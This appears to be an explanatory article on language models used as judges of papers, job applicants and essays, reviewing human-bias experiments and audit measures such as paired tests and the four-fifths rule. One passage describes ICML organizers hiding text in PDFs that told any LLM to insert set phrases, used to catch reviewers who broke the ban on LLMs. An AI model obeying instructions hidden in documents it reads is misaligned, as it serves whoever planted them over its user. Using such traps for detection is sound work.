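# Language models as judges of human work, and how to audit them for bias

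## How language models came to judge papers, job applicants and students

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned patterns from an enormous amount of text and can follow instructions in ordinary language. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. An LLM judge is an LLM that scores, ranks or decides on work or applications produced by people. Scientific conferences, employers and schools now use LLM judges, alongside older scoring software, for reading that reviewers, recruiters and teachers used to do alone. A publication, a job interview or a high school diploma may depend on the result. If an LLM judge treats some people worse because of who they are, they will rarely notice, because each person sees only their own result. An audit looks for this bias by comparing the results of many people.

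### How an LLM judge works

In the simplest arrangement, someone writes a prompt, a set of instructions in plain language. The prompt contains a rubric (the criteria and what earns each mark), the material to assess, and a request for a score, a ranking, or a yes or no in a fixed format. The model generates a reply, and ordinary software extracts the verdict from it.

Ratings are easily turned into rankings, and rankings into yes-or-no decisions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 LLMs rate how well 60 resumes fitted 30 job descriptions, 1,800 pairs in all. They then simulated a labor market in which each employer ranked applicants by these ratings and interviewed the top quarter. For applicants near the cutoff, a small change in the rating decides whether they get an interview.

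Larger systems chain many prompts together. For its 2026 meeting, the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence gave one AI review to every paper in full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which converts the paper to text and works through five stages: story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. Each stage receives the results of the earlier ones. The model can run code to check the mathematics and search the web for related work. It then drafts a review, checks the draft for unsupported claims, and revises it. The system gave no score or recommendation and replaced no human reviewer, but 13.8% of the committee members who answered a survey said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper.

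Other models are trained on past scores, and many of these are not LLMs. Developers collect work that people have already marked and adjust the software until its output comes close to those marks. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that when the state introduced new essay prompts, its scoring engine had not been trained on them, so human graders took over for a year to produce the scores it would learn from. ETS, a large American testing organization, notes that scoring engines often rely on features such as grammar, organization and word choice, which are only indirect signs of quality in tasks about reasoning.

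Employers use trained models too. The hiring company pymetrics had applicants play online games. For each client, it trained a model to distinguish the game records of at least 50 current employees from random profiles in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and applicants who scored under 0.5 were labeled "do not recommend". Such a model can reproduce the preferences that shaped the original choice of employees.

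Some screening software has no rubric and ranks applicants only by how similar their resumes are to the job description. It converts each text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and compares the lists. An able applicant who describes the right experience in unusual words may rank low. The differences between systems matter to an auditor because a new prompt can change a general model's behavior overnight, while changing a scoring engine may require thousands of new human marks.

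### How far the practice has spread

In peer review, researchers assess each other's papers before a journal or conference accepts them. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned reviewers from using LLMs in 2025 and ran two policies side by side in 2026. The conservative policy prohibited LLMs at every stage of reviewing. The permissive policy let reviewers use an LLM to understand a paper and polish their own prose, but not to identify strengths and weaknesses or to write the review. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes the organizers' small survey of past reviewers, in which about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred the permissive rule.

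Estimates of how many reviewers broke the ban vary widely with the method. The organizers hid text in each PDF that told any LLM to include two randomly chosen phrases in its output. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, reports that this method caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use LLMs, and that the conference rejected 497 papers as a penalty. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, put the share caught at around 1.5% of reviews under the ban, but in their anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, classed only 52.2% of the reviews on papers under the ban as human-written.

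The trap mostly catches people who paste a model's output straight into the form, whereas a detector may also flag a review that a person wrote and a model polished. LLM use was clearly far more common than 1.5%. It is harder to say how often a model did the judging, though 36.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy reported using an LLM in at least one way that the policy forbade.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) allowed reviewers to use LLMs in 2026 if they disclosed it. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) counted 15,899 fully AI-generated reviews and found some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews. Emi writes for the company that sells the detector, but when he ran it on ICLR reviews from 2022, it labeled no fully human review as fully AI-generated. Reviews with more AI text gave higher scores, and Emi takes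 this as a sign that reviewers had AI do the judging as well as the writing. That is plausible, but lenient reviewers may just use AI more.

Estimates of AI use in hiring vary with who runs the survey and who answers it. *The State of AI in HR 2026*, a December 2025 survey of 1,908 human-resources professionals by SHRM, their American association, found that 39% of organizations used AI in HR and 27% used it in recruiting. Among extra-large organizations, 60% used it in HR. Companies that sell hiring or resume services report higher figures. *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions* (O'Bannon, 2026) describes a MyPerfectResume survey of 1,000 hiring managers, 73% of whom said they used AI in hiring decisions. Resume Genius asked more specifically about screening, and 35% of its 1,000 respondents said their companies use AI to screen or rank resumes or applications, according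 to Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*. All these figures combine LLMs with older software.

Employers are also adopting AI interviews. Greenhouse, a vendor of recruiting software, polled 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries and found that 52% of employers use structured AI interviews, according to Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026). Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), took evidence from over 30 employers. Its report, *Recruitment rewired*, concludes that many employers who automate recruitment probably make some decisions with no meaningful human involvement, which triggers extra legal duties.

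Schools have used machine scoring the longest. Around 2016 New Jersey began pairing one human with one automated scorer for each piece of writing on its state tests, and a second human read the essay if the two scores differed widely. GovTech's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests* reports that by 2025 software alone scored about 90% of the essays. For the 2026 tests the contractor, Cambium, planned to train its engine on human scores from practice tests and expected to send 25% of responses to human scorers. Texas has machine-scored most essays on its state tests since December 2023, the Austin Chronicle reports. New Jersey officials say that Cambium's engine does not use generative AI, so it is not a prompted LLM judge. Teachers can also use general models themselves, and one in Austin told the Austin Chronicle that some of her colleagues use AI to score students' writing.

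### Why institutions adopted it

Language models came to do this judging mainly because of the volume of submissions and applications. ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026. AAAI needed more than 28,000 committee members for its 2026 meeting, nearly three times as many as the year before. The average position at pymetrics drew 2,404 applications. Applicants now use AI too, which increases the number of applications further. Greenhouse says that three in 100 applications reach an interview.

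Automated judging is cheap and fast. AAAI's system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar each. Texas expected its scoring engine to save more than $20 million a year, according to TechSpot's *Texas is replacing thousands of human exam scorers with AI*.

Many people also hope for fairer treatment. Some respondents to the AAAI survey valued the AI review as an impartial safeguard against inconsistent or malicious human reviewers. Members of the public surveyed by the ICO accepted that automated decisions could be more consistent and less biased, but worried about new biases. Both the hope and the worry are reasonable, because software can apply a single standard to everybody and that standard can still be unfair.

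### Bias, noise and calibration

A judge can make several kinds of error, and each needs a different remedy. Suppose a panel of experts has agreed on the right marks out of ten for five essays, A to E. Students from a minority group wrote B and D. Three judges then score the same essays.

| Essay | Agreed mark | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| B (minority student) | 7 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
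| C | 6 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| D (minority student) | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Judge 1 shows bias, a consistent error that follows a group or trait. It marks each minority student two points too low and everyone else correctly. Judge 2 shows noise, which is variation in verdicts on the same work that follows no group or trait. Its errors cancel out within each group, but the best essay still drops to third place. Judge 3 has a problem with calibration, which is how well scores match actual quality and mean the same thing across judges. It marks everyone two points too low, so the essays stay in the right order, but with a pass mark of six, only one of the three students who deserve to pass does so.

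Judges 1 and 3 give essays B and D the same marks. Nobody could tell the biased judge from the harsh one by looking only at the minority students' marks, so an audit needs a comparison group.

Harshness is the easiest of these faults to correct. In the ICML study, Kim and colleagues had area chairs (the senior researchers who oversee reviewers) rate the quality of reviews. To make lenient and harsh chairs comparable, they subtracted each chair's average from that chair's ratings and divided the result by the spread of those ratings. The same adjustment would correct Judge 3's scores but leave Judge 1's bias in place. Averaging the scores of several independent judges reduces noise but doesn't remove a bias they all share.

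### Single-blind and double-blind review

Blinding, an old defense against bias, removes identity signals from work before anyone judges it. An identity signal is anything in the material that indicates who the author is or which group they belong to, such as a name, an affiliation or a dialect. In single-blind peer review, reviewers know who the authors are, but authors don't know who the reviewers are. In double-blind review, which AAAI used in 2026, neither side knows who the other is. Employers can strip names and addresses from resumes, and exam boards can replace names with numbers.

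Anonymity protects reviewers too. During the discussion period for ICLR 2026, someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing platform and released the names of authors and reviewers for a large share of the papers. ICLR's organizers soon received reports of collusion attempts, threats and harassment, and they restored earlier scores.

An LLM judge may infer an author's identity or group from the writing, even after the name is removed.

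### One judge in many places

Human judges make mistakes too, but different judges tend to make different ones. An applicant whom one recruiter misjudges can try another employer, but if both employers use the same model, it will make the same mistake again. Researchers call this shared reliance on one model algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) showed that it carries risks even when no unusual event disrupts the algorithm. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani (2022) introduced the term "outcome homogenization" for cases where the same people get the bad outcome from every decision-maker.

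The best evidence from real decisions comes from pymetrics. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained its records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Some of its models served several companies, so an applicant rejected by one was automatically rejected by the others. Of the applicants who applied for ten positions, 4% got "do not recommend" from all ten. If the ten decisions had been independent, each with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been below 0.02%. This comparison is crude, since some applicants really are weaker and some positions are harder to get. But when Bommasani and colleagues ran every applicant through every pymetrics model, each received at least one recommendation, including those who had been rejected everywhere they applied.

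Choosing a different vendor may help less than expected. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared LLMs on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both erred, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models had more correlated errors. In a simulated labor market, 20 employers each picked an LLM at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview at all, compared with 0.3% if employers had chosen applicants independently at random. Part of that gap is legitimate, because competent judges should agree on which applicants are poor matches.

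*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) disputes the conclusion that a shared algorithm leaves more people without work. Each firm hires the best candidate still available, so someone the first firm passes over may be the next firm's top choice, and the same number of jobs get filled either way. This is a good reply to the claim about numbers, but it does little for the particular people whom the shared model underrates, and the paper accepts that monoculture will probably change who is excluded. The reply also fits a job market better than a test with a fixed pass mark, where failing one student doesn't open a place for another. GovTech reports that AI grading errors were blamed for 1,400 incorrect scores on Massachusetts's state tests in 2025.

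Using a single model can also turn random errors into consistent ones. A tired recruiter who dislikes a turn of phrase affects only the applications that recruiter reads, but a model that always returns the same score for the same input will repeat an equally arbitrary penalty wherever institutions use it. This consistency helps auditors, who can resubmit a file with one detail changed and see whether the verdict changes. Researchers studying bias in human judges needed less direct methods, because people remember what they have read and their judgment varies from day to day.

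## What experiments on human judges found

A human judge would recognize a paper the second time, so researchers usually give the same work to different judges and randomly assign the name each judge sees. This is a paired test, which compares judgments of identical material submitted under different identity signals. When the judges are recruiters and the applicants are invented, researchers call it a correspondence experiment. Such experiments go back more than fifty years, and anyone who audits an LLM judge will want to compare its bias with that of the recruiters.

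### Famous and unknown authors

One of the best-known studies, Peters and Ceci's *Peer-review practices of psychological journals* (1982), had no random assignment. Peters and Ceci took 12 published articles by researchers at prestigious American psychology departments and replaced the names and institutions with invented ones, such as the Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential. They then resubmitted each article to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. All 12 journals showed referees the authors' names, and they normally rejected about 80% of submissions. Three of the 38 editors and reviewers recognized a resubmission, which left nine articles to go through review. The journals rejected eight of them. Sixteen of the 18 referees recommended against publication, in many cases because of "serious methodological flaws".

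Peters and Ceci suggested that the original authors had benefited from the prestige of their universities. But they resubmitted nothing under the original names, so nobody knows how many of the articles would have failed on a second try even with those names. The study drew 55 published commentaries, according to Snodgrass's literature review, *Single- Versus Double-Blind Reviewing*. In one of them, *Barriers to Scientific Contributions*, Armstrong (1982) pointed out that one acceptance in nine is 11%, which does not differ significantly from the journals' usual 20%. If the journals had accepted a fifth of all papers at random, they would have taken one or none of the nine about 44% of the time. Armstrong still thought bias was the better explanation. He noted that the one accepted article carried the name of a real university, North Dakota, though so did one of the rejected ones. He wanted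 someone to repeat the study at journals with blind review, where the authors' status could not explain a rejection.

Later experiments supplied the missing comparison by showing different referees the same manuscript. Okike and colleagues wrote a fake study of communication in surgery, attributed it to two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, and planted five subtle errors in it. An orthopedics journal sent it to reviewers, and 62 of the 119 who responded saw the names. According to Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016), 87% of the reviewers who saw the names recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who did not. Okike told Retraction Watch in *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities* (2016) that the names raised ratings by about one point on a ten-point scale.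 Both groups found the same number of errors, on average fewer than one of the five. Because the reviewers found so few, the experiment could hardly have detected a difference in how carefully the two groups read.

No reviewer saw the paper under an unknown name, so the 19-point gap could mean that reviewers favored a famous author or that they were harsher on anonymous papers. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) added a version with a little-known author's name. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, had written a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. A journal editor invited about 3,300 people to review it. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's and some no name. The table shows the recommendations of the 313 reviewers whose invitations named no author, so that the name could not influence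 who agreed to review.

| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65.3% | 24.8% | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| None | 48.2% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 1.8% |
| Smith | 22.5% | 18.6% | 38.2% | 20.6% |

Reviewers rejected the paper 17 percentage points more often when they saw the novice's name than when the author was anonymous, and 26 points less often when they saw the laureate's. Those who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the data supported the conclusions, although all reviewers had the same data and conclusions. Huber and colleagues call this a halo effect, in which a good impression of a person improves judgments of the details of their work.

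The disadvantage shrank when the invitation itself named the author. Of the people who answered, 38.5% agreed to review a paper by Smith and 28.5% a paper by Inoua, but those who agreed to review Inoua judged him more mildly, and his disadvantage compared with anonymous review was no longer statistically significant. The study also covers only one paper and a very wide gap in status, since Smith had 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42.

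Ordinary prestige also matters, though it is harder to measure. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) ran an experiment on all 500 papers under review at a conference on web search and data mining. They randomly split the reviewers into two groups, only one of which could see authors' names and affiliations, and gave each paper two reviewers from each group. They used the blinded pair's average verdict as a measure of the paper's quality, then tested whether reviewers who could see who wrote the papers rated some of them more favorably than that measure would predict.

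Having a famous author multiplied a paper's odds of a favorable review by 1.63. Having an author from a top-50 university multiplied them by 1.58, and having one from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook by 2.10. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a multiplier of 2.10 turns a 25% chance of a favorable review into about 41%.

The true effects may be smaller. Two blinded reviews are only a rough guide to a paper's quality, since the scores that two blinded reviewers gave the same paper had a correlation of just 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. If people at top companies do write better papers, some of the quality that the blinded scores miss will look like an effect of the company's name. Reviewers also bid for the papers they wanted, and those who saw names bid more often for papers from top universities and companies. However,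 the reviewers who were shown names saw them only on the bidding and review pages, not in the PDFs, and Tomkins and colleagues think this may have weakened the effect.

The evidence on gender is weaker. At WSDM the multiplier for papers with at least one female author was 0.78, which was not statistically significant on its own but became so when Tomkins and colleagues pooled it with earlier experiments. In the classic 1968 study, Goldberg had female college students rate the same essays under the name John T. McKay or Joan T. McKay, and they preferred John's. Snodgrass reports that two decades later, a meta-analysis of over a hundred such comparisons found the average difference negligible. Of those comparisons, 73% showed no significant effect, 20% favored John and 7% favored Joan.

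### Names on job applications

In the most famous hiring experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent employers equivalent resumes under different names. Resumes with distinctively white names, such as Emily and Greg, received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha and Jamal (Becker Friedman Institute, *A Discrimination Report Card*, 2024).

In a much larger experiment, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. They chose up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company, each in a different county, and sent each job four pairs of applications. One application in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other had a distinctively white name. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A Black name lowered the chance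 of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the contact rate for Black names.

Part of the drop from 50% to 9% is arithmetic, because Kline and colleagues' contact rate was nearly three times that of the earlier experiment. That puts the earlier rate at a little over 8%. At an average rate of 8%, a gap of 2.1 points would mean about 30% more callbacks for white names. Kline and colleagues suggest that their high contact rate may explain some of the difference, and that very large employers may be less biased.

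The average also doesn't show how much companies differ. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, and they expect no more than about one of the 23 to be a false alarm. Some companies clearly favored men and others women, but the average gender gap was close to zero, so an audit that reported only the average would have missed this discrimination.

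Industry explained roughly half of the variation between companies, while geography explained little. Racial gaps were much smaller at companies where callbacks came from a few central phone numbers, which suggests that how companies organize recruiting matters. The gaps differed little between the outside vendors that run companies' application websites, so Kline and colleagues doubt that screening algorithms caused the differences between companies.

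### What changed when institutions hid names

Single-blind review is still the most common kind in most disciplines, partly by tradition and partly because skeptics doubt that the benefits of anonymity outweigh its drawbacks, according to an article for LSE (2023). Simple before-and-after comparisons do little to resolve that doubt. When the journal *Behavioral Ecology* switched to double-blind review in 2001, its share of papers with female first authors rose, but Tomkins and colleagues note that it also rose at comparable journals that had not switched.

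In the first large randomized experiment on blinding, the *American Economic Review* hid the author's identity on every other submission from 1987 to 1989. *The Effects of Double-Blind versus Single-Blind Reviewing* (Blank, 1991) compared the two halves, 1,498 papers in total. Referees were more critical when they did not know the author, and acceptance rates were lower. Authors at the top universities did about as well either way, and so did authors at colleges and low-ranked universities. Authors at universities just below the top and authors outside academia did worse when their names were hidden. In some groups the acceptance rate fell by more than seven percentage points, according to Snodgrass. Blank found no significant difference between women and men.

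Her result suggests that some of the gap in Okike's experiment may exist because reviewers are harsher on anonymous papers in general. In 2011 the American Economic Association announced that it would end double-blind review. It said that anonymity had become hard to maintain and that referees lost useful information, such as information about conflicts of interest.

The largest trial at a journal came three decades after Blank's. Between 2019 and 2022, *Functional Ecology* randomly assigned all 3,739 research papers it received to single-blind or double-blind review, and sent 1,432 of them to reviewers. *Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions* (Fox and colleagues, 2023) found that when reviewers could see the names, first authors from richer countries and from countries with better average English had an advantage in ratings and in invitations to revise or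 resubmit. Fox and colleagues concluded that hiding the names substantially reduced this advantage. The Bookseller's *British Ecological Society to transition to anonymous peer review* reports that differences between men and women did not change.

Hilda Bastian examined the trial's data for PLOS Blogs in *Unpacking the Biggest Trial Yet of Naming Authors in Peer Review* and became less confident in its findings. All three researchers were editors of the journal they were studying, and she could find no analysis plan from before the trial. The researchers also counted both an invitation to revise and a rejection that allowed resubmission as success, and one of the prestige effects was statistically significant only when they combined the two outcomes. Editors who could see who the authors were were also more likely to send papers from rich or English-speaking countries out to review. Srivastava,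 Bernardino and colleagues (2024), in *Editors Are Biased Too*, reanalyzed the same data and found that editors' decisions were biased even after allowing for the reviewers' bias and the quality of the paper, a problem that hiding names from reviewers doesn't address.

Bastian lists ten randomized trials of hiding authors' names at journals, and most found no effect. The three largest before Fox's were all at prominent medical journals, and the researchers reported no effect or a small one among reviewers who had not guessed the authors. Some trials measured the quality of reviews rather than bias. In one of these, *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* from 1990, blinding succeeded for 73% of reviewers and raised the average quality of reviews from 3.1 to 3.5 on a five-point scale. Snodgrass describes a small trial at a pediatrics journal in which authors with long publication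 records got better scores from blinded reviewers, so being identified had apparently worked against them. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* notes that controlled studies are few, often cover a single journal or conference, and can reach incompatible conclusions.

If reputation predicts good work, hiding it should make selection worse. In *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, Uchida (2025) tested this at Cosyne, a neuroscience conference. She randomly assigned 245 reviewers to see authors' names or not, and gave each of 657 submissions two reviewers of each kind. Five years later, she looked up what had happened to the papers.

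Reviewers who saw names scored papers by students nearly 0.25 standard deviations below other papers. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores usually spread around their average.) Among blinded reviewers, that gap was over 60% smaller, and the gap between higher- and lower-ranked institutions was around 30% smaller. Uchida found that blinding had no significant effect on gender gaps. The papers that blinded reviewers would have chosen later did about as well as the others, and she could rule out an average difference of more than five citations. Cosyne's reviewers see only a two-page summary, so they had more reason than most to rely on names, but seeing names did not help them pick better papers.

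Uchida also asked reviewers at the same conference to predict how submissions would turn out. She attributes most of the student gap to considerations other than a paper's quality, mainly the reviewers' expectation that students would give worse talks, and some to mistaken beliefs about the papers. Neither factor explained the gap between institutions, which is consistent with a plain preference for prestigious ones.

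*Blinded versus Unblinded Review* reports a different result for students. In its experiment on 530 submissions to an academic conference, reviewers who saw names favored first authors who were PhD students and disfavored Asian first authors compared with white ones. Male first authors got slightly higher ratings whether or not reviewers saw names, and their advantage was larger under double-blind review. As at Cosyne, blinded and unblinded review predicted eventual publication about equally well.

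Some prejudices concern the content of the work, so removing names does not prevent them. Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues (2026), in *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?*, used a language model to classify 15,645 reviews from conferences on language technology. Reviewers showed bias much more often toward papers about languages other than English, and it was usually negative. Most often, they demanded that a finding hold in other languages when the authors had never claimed it would. If researchers tend to study the languages they speak, this habit will disadvantage some nationalities even when no reviewer knows who wrote the paper.

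The best-known example of blinding comes from orchestra auditions. In the 1970s and 1980s, many American orchestras began to put a screen between the musician and the jury. In *Orchestrating Impartiality*, Goldin and Rouse (2000) used audition records to compare how the same musicians did with and without the screen, and concluded that the screen made women more likely to advance and to get the job. They warned in their abstract that some estimates were imprecise, with large standard errors, and that one persistent effect went in the opposite direction.

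The simple comparison also goes against the claim that screens helped women, because women as a group succeeded less often in blind auditions than in open ones. Goldin and Rouse attributed this to the screen attracting more women with weaker records. That is possible, but their conclusion then depends on the minority of musicians who auditioned both ways. In 2019 the statistician Andrew Gelman and other critics argued, fairly, that the data were too noisy to support the confident claims people had based on them. Screens may well have helped women, but this study is weak evidence that they did.

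### When blinding backfires

In a French experiment, hiding names on resumes made firms less likely to interview and hire minority candidates. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) studied a program in which the public employment service offered to anonymize resumes for firms that were hiring. Firms could refuse, and those that agreed were randomly assigned to receive resumes with or without names.

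Part of the explanation is that employers who volunteer for an anti-discrimination program tend to be those that already treat minority applicants comparatively well. Hiding the names removed an advantage these applicants had, while the employers most likely to discriminate could stay out. A compulsory program might therefore have had a different result.

The other part concerns how recruiters read a resume. A spell of unemployment usually counts against an applicant. A recruiter who can see that the applicant belongs to a minority may attribute some of it to discrimination or a harder start, and count it less. When the resume is anonymized, the recruiter still sees the disadvantages that often go with belonging to a minority but doesn't know the applicant belongs to one, and so counts them in full.

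The effect of blinding therefore depends on how judges used the information it hides. Hiding a name helps people who were marked down because of it, but hurts them if judges used it to make allowances, or to give an author from a good but not famous department the benefit of the doubt, as Blank's referees may have done. An institution can't use the principle that names shouldn't matter to predict which will happen.

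### Marking with and without names

Many students take one exam that their own teacher marks and another that a stranger marks without knowing who they are, so comparing the two scores can reveal bias. Lavy (2008) made this comparison using Israel's high school matriculation exams, in which students receive both kinds of score in the same subject. In every subject he examined, boys did worse relative to girls when their own teacher did the marking, which is the opposite of what bias against girls would produce.

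This method has a weakness, because the two scores come from different exams and a teacher knows things about a student that a stranger does not. Boys might also behave differently in the two exams. Lavy tested several such explanations and found no support for them. The size of the gap varied widely with the teacher's characteristics, which also suggests that the marking caused it.

Hanna and Linden (2012) ran an exam competition for children in India, recruited teachers to mark the papers, and put a randomly chosen age, sex and caste on each cover sheet. Because they assigned caste at random, any average difference in scores between castes had to come from the markers. Papers labeled as lower-caste scored worse by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. An earlier version of the study traced this penalty to lower-caste teachers and found no sign of it among higher-caste ones. If that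 is right, choosing lower-caste markers would not have prevented the bias.

### How much verdicts vary when no name changes

Two panels can disagree about a paper even if neither is biased. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In 2014 the organizers selected 170 of the 1,678 submissions and had two separate committees review each one. The organizers accepted a paper if either committee wanted it. According to a summary by Tomkins and colleagues, between 38% and 64% of the accepted papers would have been accepted again if the conference had repeated its selection.

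NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with a tenth of a much larger pool of papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, found that the two committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and that a rerun would replace about half of the accepted list. The second figure is larger because it is a share of the accepted papers, not of all the papers reviewed. For example, if two committees each accept 24 papers out of 100 and disagree about 24, each has accepted 12 papers that the other rejected, which is half of its list. If both committees had chosen at random, they would have disagreed on about 36 papers, and three quarters of the list would have changed. The committees did much better than that, but the outcome for an author near the cutoff still depended heavily on luck. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that accepting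 fewer papers would make the results more arbitrary.

These experiments also bear on the old argument over whether bias or luck explains the rejections in Peters and Ceci's study. If a previously accepted article had an even chance of being accepted again, as at NeurIPS in 2021, the journals would have accepted at most one of the nine only about 2% of the time. By that standard, bias explains the rejections better than luck does, but nobody knows whether psychology journals around 1980 were as consistent as NeurIPS.

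For any one person, noise usually matters more than bias. Two reviewers of the same paper at WSDM would typically differ by about 1.1 standard deviations, given the correlation of 0.38. At Cosyne, showing the names widened the gap between students and everyone else by around 0.15 standard deviations. A student's terrible score is therefore more likely to come from an unlucky draw of reviewers than from prejudice. Over hundreds of students, the lucky and unlucky draws cancel out but the 0.15 remains, so an auditor needs many cases to detect it. The laureate effect in Huber's experiment is the exception, because it was large enough to detect with about a hundred reviewers per version.

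Agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are fair, because a shared prejudice also makes judges agree. Sun, Barry Danfa and Teplitskiy studied a leading computer science conference and found that double-blind review reduced bias but may have increased disagreement between reviewers. In *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (Information Matters, 2022), they suggest that the choice of rating scale could be an even more important remedy than anonymity. A plausible reason for any extra disagreement is that reviewers who can see a famous name all lean the same way. An institution that judged its blinding policy only by how often reviewers agreed might therefore go back to showing names.

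### Comparing a model with people

Some of the effects found in human judges have no counterpart in a model because they depend on reviewers choosing what to review. Reviewers at WSDM chose papers partly by who had written them, and Huber's milder reviewers had agreed to review a paper by an unknown author. An LLM judge scores whatever it receives, so the fairest comparison is with human experiments in which a name could influence only the verdict, as with Huber's anonymous invitations or Hanna and Linden's cover sheets.

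A model's bias should also be compared with human bias in the same kind of decision. A vendor whose model calls back 20% more white applicants than Black ones could cite the 2004 experiment and claim that the model is less biased than human recruiters. The same model would look more biased than recruiters if it were compared with the large employers in the 2022 study. Even the direction of a bias may differ between settings, as it did for PhD students at two conferences. An employer or a journal will learn more by testing its own recruiters or reviewers than by using a figure from a famous study.

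A model may also penalize employment gaps less for applicants with certain names, as French recruiters seem to have done. If it does, removing names will make those applicants' gaps count more against them. An auditor can check by having the model score the same files with and without names and seeing which applicants score higher in each version.

Noise is much easier to measure in a model than in people. NeurIPS had to recruit a second committee to find out how much its decisions depended on luck, whereas an auditor can easily run an unchanged file through the model again. This test is worth doing before swapping any names. A model that reverses its decision on 10% of resumes when nothing has changed will also reverse about 10% when the name changes, even if names have no effect on its decisions.

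## What to measure and what the law requires

A model that judges the same file consistently can still be unfair, and auditors, courts and regulators define unfairness in different ways. Some compare how often each group succeeds, some change the name on a file and check whether the verdict changes, and others compare the verdicts given to people of equal ability. These measures can contradict each other on the same data, so an auditor who picks a measure after seeing the results may be able to make almost any model look good.

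### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The simplest measure uses only outcomes. A group's selection rate is the number of its members who get through divided by the number who applied. The impact ratio compares that rate with the rate of the most selected group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

If an employer interviews 300 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 250 of 1,000 from group B, the selection rates are 30% and 25%. Group B's impact ratio is 0.25 ÷ 0.30, or 0.83.

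In 1978, US federal agencies set a cutoff of 0.8 for this ratio in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under this four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate that the employer may have to justify. Group B's ratio meets the cutoff.

The rule is only a rough screen because it ignores the number of applicants. An employer who picks three of ten people from one group and two of ten from another has a ratio of 0.67 and fails, although one more selection from the second group would have made the rates equal. In the pool of 2,000, by contrast, chance would produce a gap of five points or more only about 1% of the time if the model treated both groups alike. Under the guidelines, agencies may disregard a gap that fails the rule if it rests on a few people. They may also treat a gap that passes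 as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, so a ratio of 0.83 does not rule out a finding of adverse impact.

The ratio also depends heavily on whether the auditor counts selections or rejections. A first filter that passes 98% of group A and 90% of group B has an impact ratio of 0.92, but it rejects members of group B five times as often as members of group A.

### The score change when only the name changes

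The impact ratio cannot show why a gap exists. A paired test isolates one possible cause by submitting each file under two names. Its basic result is an average:

average score change = sum of (score under name 1 − score under name 2) ÷ number of files

With yes-or-no verdicts, only the discordant pairs matter, meaning identical submissions that received different verdicts. The auditor counts the pairs in which only the first name succeeded, subtracts the number in which only the second did, and divides by the total number of pairs.

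Suppose the employer above interviews everyone who scores over a fixed cutoff. An auditor resubmits group B's 1,000 files under names typical of group A, and the model now selects 330 of them instead of 250. Ninety files gained an interview and ten lost one, so the original names lowered group B's selection rate by eight percentage points. Most of this penalty did not show up in the impact ratio because group B had the stronger files, which would have been selected at a higher rate than group A's 30% if names had not affected the scores.

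A second employer selects 300 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 200 of 1,000 from group B. The employer fails the four-fifths rule, but changing the applicants' names does not change who is selected. Its model gives heavy weight to years of experience, and members of group B have fewer.

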